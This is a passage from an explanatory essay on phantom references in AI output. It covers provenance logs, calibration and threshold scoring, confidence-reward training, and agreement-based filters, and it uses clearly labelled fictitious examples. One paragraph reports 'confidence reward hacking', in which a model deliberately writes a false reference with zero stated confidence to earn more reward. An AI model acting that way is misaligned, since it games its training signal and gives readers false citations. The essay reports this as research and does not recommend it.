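Suppose all these methods worked perfectly. A nurse named Ida Brandt, also fictitious, writes a web page about night work without using AI. She says that "Ortmann and Vey showed in 'Nocturnal Work and Memory Loss' that nurses forget more at night", which she copied from a colleague's slides. No such paper exists. An AI company records her name, the web address, the date and an exact copy of the page, then trains a model on it.

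The model later repeats the sentence and correctly cites Brandt's page as the document that taught it. A detector correctly reports that a person wrote the page, and the company's log is accurate in every detail. But the reference is still a phantom, because the record establishes only that

- Brandt wrote that Ortmann and Vey showed this.

It does not establish that

- Ortmann and Vey showed this.

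Many of the papers that cite the Van der Geer phantom, a made-up article, have real authors, real journals and working identifiers, and most of them were published before ChatGPT was released. A provenance log would describe each paper accurately without recording that one of the articles in its bibliography does not exist.

*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of research on data provenance, distinguishes systems that preserve the link to a source while producing an answer from those that search afterwards for sources to support it. Neither approach alone solves this problem, because a preserved link leads back to Brandt's page, and a later search may find another page that cites the same nonexistent source.

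### What a record of support would contain

Catching such errors would require a record of each claim and its evidence, not just of the page. The table shows what this record might contain for the claim that night shifts cause dementia.

| Information needed | Entry for the made-up example |
|---|---|
| Exact claim and where it appears | "Night shifts cause dementia", in the journalist's second paragraph |
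| Cited work and proof that it exists | Ortmann's 2015 paper, listed on the publisher's own page |
| Passage that bears on the claim | Nurses recalled fewer words from a list after a night shift |
| Where the source got the finding | Its own data |
| Judgement | Does not support the claim |
| Who checked it, when and how | A named reviewer read the full text in May 2026 |
| Later corrections or retractions | None |

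Each row guards against a known kind of error. Recording the exact wording preserves qualifications such as "may", and requiring proof from the publisher rules out index entries that rest only on other papers' citations. If the source took its finding from an earlier paper, the reviewer has to trace the finding to the original data. The record for Brandt's claim would stop at the second row, because no publisher lists the paper.

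None of the tracing systems described above keeps a record like this, although parts of one exist elsewhere. Nanopublications, a format for publishing single scientific claims in machine-readable form, record where each claim came from and who published it. But the format does not guarantee that anyone has compared the claim with its source. Tools such as BibAgent can suggest a relevant passage and a judgement, but a person would still have to check the doubtful cases.

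The main obstacle to checking references by hand is the amount of work. At ten minutes each, the 111 million references in Zhao and colleagues' audit would take a person 18.5 million hours to check. Checking the most influential papers first would help more, since errors in them reach the most readers.

Records of origin would still be useful after a checker finds an error. For example, a company that had logged the address of the retracted *Cureus* article on bixonimania could find its copy and remove it, or add the retraction notice, before training the next model. Without a log, the company would have to search its training data for the article's wording.

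## What calibration can and cannot stop

Nobody can check every reference by hand, so it would help if a model could estimate how likely each one is to be right. Readers could then check the doubtful references first, and the model could leave out the least likely ones. But a model's estimates depend on the text it learned from, so it can give a false attribution that many pages repeat as high a probability as a true one.

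### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues use this comparison to explain calibration in language models. To measure it, researchers group a model's answers by stated confidence and count how many answers in each group are right, as in this made-up example with 100 references.

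| Stated confidence | References | Real | Share real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 10 points |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 0 points |

The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12

A model can have zero calibration error and still be useless for finding false references. Of the 100 references, 60 are real, so a model that stated 60 per cent confidence in every one would have no calibration error, but readers would not know which to check. The *Brier score* takes this into account. It is the average of (q − a)², where q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores 0.233, slightly better than the 0.240 of the model that always states 60 per cent.

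Later training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The charts show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward.

### When to withhold a reference

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability q of being right, its expected score for answering is

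q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so the model gains by answering when its confidence exceeds the threshold and by abstaining when it does not. A wrong answer costs 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives the middle figure as 2, apparently by mistake.)

A model that is 80 per cent sure of a reference should therefore give it at t = 0.5, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. At t = 0.9 the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should withhold it.

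The right threshold depends on how much harm a false reference does. If a real one saves a researcher ten minutes and a false one wastes ninety, the harm is nine times the benefit and t should be 0.9. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harms, which differ between users and tasks. They think a stated threshold is useful even if somewhat arbitrary, because it makes the scoring rules explicit to the model.

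A model can also withhold part of a reference. In Topaz and colleagues' test, references to real papers nearly always had the right journal and year, but only about half of the author lists were correct. At t = 0.9, a model with that record and no better way to judge each case should give the title, journal and year but leave out the full list of authors.

### Training models to report their confidence

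Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to state a confidence with each answer. The reward combines correctness with the Brier score:

reward = a − (q − a)²

If the model's chance of being right is p and it states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model earns the most reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true chance that it is right.

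If the confidence penalty is too large, a model can get a higher reward for a deliberately false reference than for an honest answer. Doubling the penalty makes the expected reward for an honest answer p − 2p(1 − p), which is −0.12 when p is 0.3. A model that deliberately writes a false reference and states zero confidence in it gets a reward of zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking* and show that it can arise on practical datasets. They also prove that Damani and colleagues' reward belongs to the same family as threshold scoring. Averaging the threshold score over every t from 0 to 1, with a weight of 2(1 − t), produces that reward.

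Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require information from several passages, some of which they had removed. Their method produced a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reinforcement learning, with almost the same accuracy. On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.40 before any reinforcement learning. An average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still large for someone deciding whether to trust a reference.

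Training a model to follow a threshold in the prompt proved harder. When other researchers tried this earlier, the model behaved almost identically at every threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a common training step that rescales the rewards for each question. For example, if a model answers a question four times and is right twice, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 1, 1, −9 and −9 at t = 0.9. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation turns both sets into 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect.

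He and colleagues removed the division and limited the size of the penalties at high thresholds. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights abstained on more questions, up from about 19 per cent to about 49 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent, well short of the requested 90. A larger model with 30 billion weights came much closer, falling short of the requested accuracy by an average of only 0.1 percentage points when all eight tests were pooled.

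But the larger model did badly on SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual recall that is probably closer to recalling a reference than the mathematics tests are. Its accuracy fell short by an average of 37 points, compared with 45 for a model that got every answer wrong. He and colleagues explain that errors on such tests more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model with less basis for telling good answers from bad. This training may therefore help least with obscure papers, where models most need to abstain.

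### Asking the same question again

A model tends to give different details each time it is asked about a reference it invented, so repeated questioning can expose the invention without a database. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, borrowed this idea from detectives who interview witnesses separately. They had several models each suggest 1,000 titles on computer science topics, then asked each model three times, in separate sessions, who wrote each of its titles. If the names differed, the title was probably invented.

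GPT-4 invented 46.8 per cent of the titles it suggested. The method scored 0.878 for GPT-4, where the score is the chance of ranking a real title above an invented one and 0.5 is guessing. Asking whether the paper existed worked about as well for GPT-4 but less well for ChatGPT. These models are now obsolete, but one of GPT-4's mistakes shows how an invented title can produce a consistent answer if it is close to a famous one. GPT-4 invented the title "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and credited it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

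*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser's audit of ten models, tested two simple filters on whole references.

| Where the reference appeared | Share real |
|---|---|
| One of three attempts by the same model | 28.6% |
| At least two of three attempts | 88.9% |
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |

These figures may overstate how well the filters work. Some of the audit's prompts gave every model the same list of real papers to choose from. If the analysis included those answers, models would have agreed on real references without recalling them. The filters also discard real references that only one model finds, which are likely to be the less famous ones.

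For answers in ordinary sentences, software must first work out which ones mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and grouped two answers together if each implied the other. They then calculated how evenly the answers were spread across the groups:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

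Here p₁ is the share of answers in the first group, and so on. H is zero if all ten answers agree and 0.69 if they divide evenly between two meanings. On average across 30 combinations of models and question sets, this measure had a 0.79 chance of ranking a wrong answer as more uncertain than a right one. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to detect arbitrary errors and state that it is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data.

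### When the training text is wrong

Suppose a model's training text includes 100 passages that attribute a quotation, and 97 of them credit the same wrong person. A model that reproduced those proportions would give the wrong name 97 per cent of the time. Someone who asked ten times would get that name in all ten answers about 74 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰). The entropy of the answers, H, would be about 0.13, compared with 1.61 if the model made up an answer and was equally likely to give any of five names. A filter that checks whether repeated answers agree would therefore let the error through.

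A threshold of 0.9 wouldn't stop the false attribution either. At 97 per cent confidence, the model's expected score for answering is 0.97 − 0.03 × 9 = 0.70 points, but it loses 9 points each time because the name is wrong. The model is well calibrated against its training text, where 97 per cent of the passages give that name, but not against the facts.

Training with verified answers can correct a model's average confidence without showing which attributions are wrong. If a model is 97 per cent confident in each of 100 attributions and only 80 are right, training might lower its confidence to 80 per cent for all of them. The model would then be calibrated on this group, but if it answered only when more than 90 per cent confident (t = 0.9), it would withhold the 80 true attributions along with the 20 false ones. If the people who wrote the answer key took a wrong name from the same web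 pages the model learned from, training would reward the error.

*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of common misconceptions, introduced the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely given the training text, and warned that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) found that most errors on that test stayed the same when researchers reworded the prompt, while errors on the medical test Med-HALT were much more random. This difference fits the distinction between inherited and invented errors, although neither test traced individual errors to the training text.

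Krestnikov's smaller models showed little or no preference for correct answers over a consistent false rule. Krestnikov also trained models with up to 3.08 billion weights. The correct answer's share of the probability was 5 points above an even split when the problem gave no clue to which of several errors would appear with it, but 7 points below when the model could learn to predict the error from the problem. Predictable errors are therefore harder to filter out, and a misattribution that always names the same person is highly predictable.

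A model sometimes has the information it needs to correct an error it inherited. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it answers. Without the adjustment, the model credited Plato with the line "Only the dead have seen the end of war", which the test's answer key attributes to George Santayana. With it, the model answered that people often credit Plato but that the line is not in his works. The weights evidently contained both the misattribution and the doubt about it, perhaps because the training text did too. The adjustment was far from reliable: among 16 questions about misquotations, it turned four false answers true and two true answers false. It is also less likely to help with an obscure phantom reference that nobody has publicly corrected.

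A model can also repeat an error consistently without having inherited it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from an exercise in which 53 computer science students had models answer each question 50 times. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time for most questions, but 48 per cent of those repeated answers were wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that over 68 per cent of two models' confident errors persisted through ten repetitions. Among answers to which the models gave at least 95 per cent probability, repetition barely helped to separate right from wrong. This is a severe test because models nearly always repeat such answers, but readers are also most likely to trust them.

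A model can also invent a reference and produce it consistently, and the recurring nonexistent article credited to Ben Williamson may be an example. Seeing the same reference five times shows that the model is very likely to produce it, but not whether the work exists.

### When models agree on a mistake

Asking several models helps only if their errors are reasonably independent. In the quotation example, three models trained on the same 100 passages would all give the wrong name about 91 per cent of the time (0.97³). Their agreement would show that the attribution is common, which a web search would also show.

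Models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a multiple-choice question, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

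*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. With three wrong options, random choices would match a third of the time, but the models matched substantially more often. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. As models improve, their agreement may therefore become less informative, because they make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of the mistakes that remain.

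Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But part of the correlation comes from how error is measured. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so even models that always answered 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

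Multiple-choice tests probably exaggerate how often models would agree on an invented reference. Two models that get a four-option question wrong will often pick the same answer, but they can make up a title and a list of authors in countless ways. That helps explain why checking for agreement between models worked so well in Naser's audit. Models from the same family still overlapped much more than others. On a scale where 1 means identical lists of titles, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano scored 0.54, while most pairs scored between 0.15 and 0.25. Agreement among three models from one company is therefore weaker evidence that a reference is real than agreement among three from different companies.

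Filters of this kind also change which false references survive. Suppose 1,000 false references consist of 900 inventions and 100 inherited errors, and a filter catches 90 per cent of the inventions but only 10 per cent of the inherited errors. It leaves 90 of each. The total falls by 82 per cent, but the inherited share rises from a tenth to a half. These numbers are made up, but the inherited share rises whenever a filter is better at catching inventions. The remaining errors are also harder for readers to notice, because a search is more likely to turn up other pages that repeat them.

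This can affect the tests themselves. Agrawal and colleagues counted a title as real if a web search for its exact words returned any result. That rule matched experts' judgements well in 2023, but today it would count Williamson's phantom title as real.

### Whether a hedge survives copying

Even an accurate statement of doubt helps only the people who see it. A chatbot may give a reference and estimate a 60 per cent chance that the paper exists. If an author copies only the reference, the published page has no warning for later readers or for models trained on it.

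Research suggests that models often drop the limits on a claim when they summarize it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: replacing a specific group or quantity with a general statement, changing a past-tense result to the present tense, and turning a description into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment helped 40 of the 60 patients" might become "the treatment helps patients".

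Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained such broad conclusions, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals, so this broadening isn't inevitable. Lowering the randomness of the output also reduced it.

For full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles on this measure. Human copying is probably less careful on average than these summaries. Greenberg, who studied papers on a muscle disease, found an author who had turned a hypothesis into a finding by leaving out "may".

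Some of the doubt expressed in a paper is lost before anyone summarizes it. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) had a model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. In some fields, the model gave higher ratings when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. A search tool that can open only the abstract may therefore miss some of the authors' reservations. The study used one model and a small set of journals from a single publisher.

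None of these studies tested what happens to a chatbot's doubts about a reference. Researchers could give authors a list of references with stated confidence levels, ask them to write a short review, and count how many of the warnings appear in the finished text. They could then have a model summarise the reviews and count again.

Until someone does this, withholding a doubtful reference seems safer than hedging it. If a well-calibrated model supplies 100 references, each with 60 per cent confidence, about 40 are false, and writers who drop the warnings could publish all 40 as ordinary references. If the model withheld every reference below 90 per cent confidence, it would supply none of them. It would also withhold about 60 real references, but a search tool could recover many of those from publishers' records.
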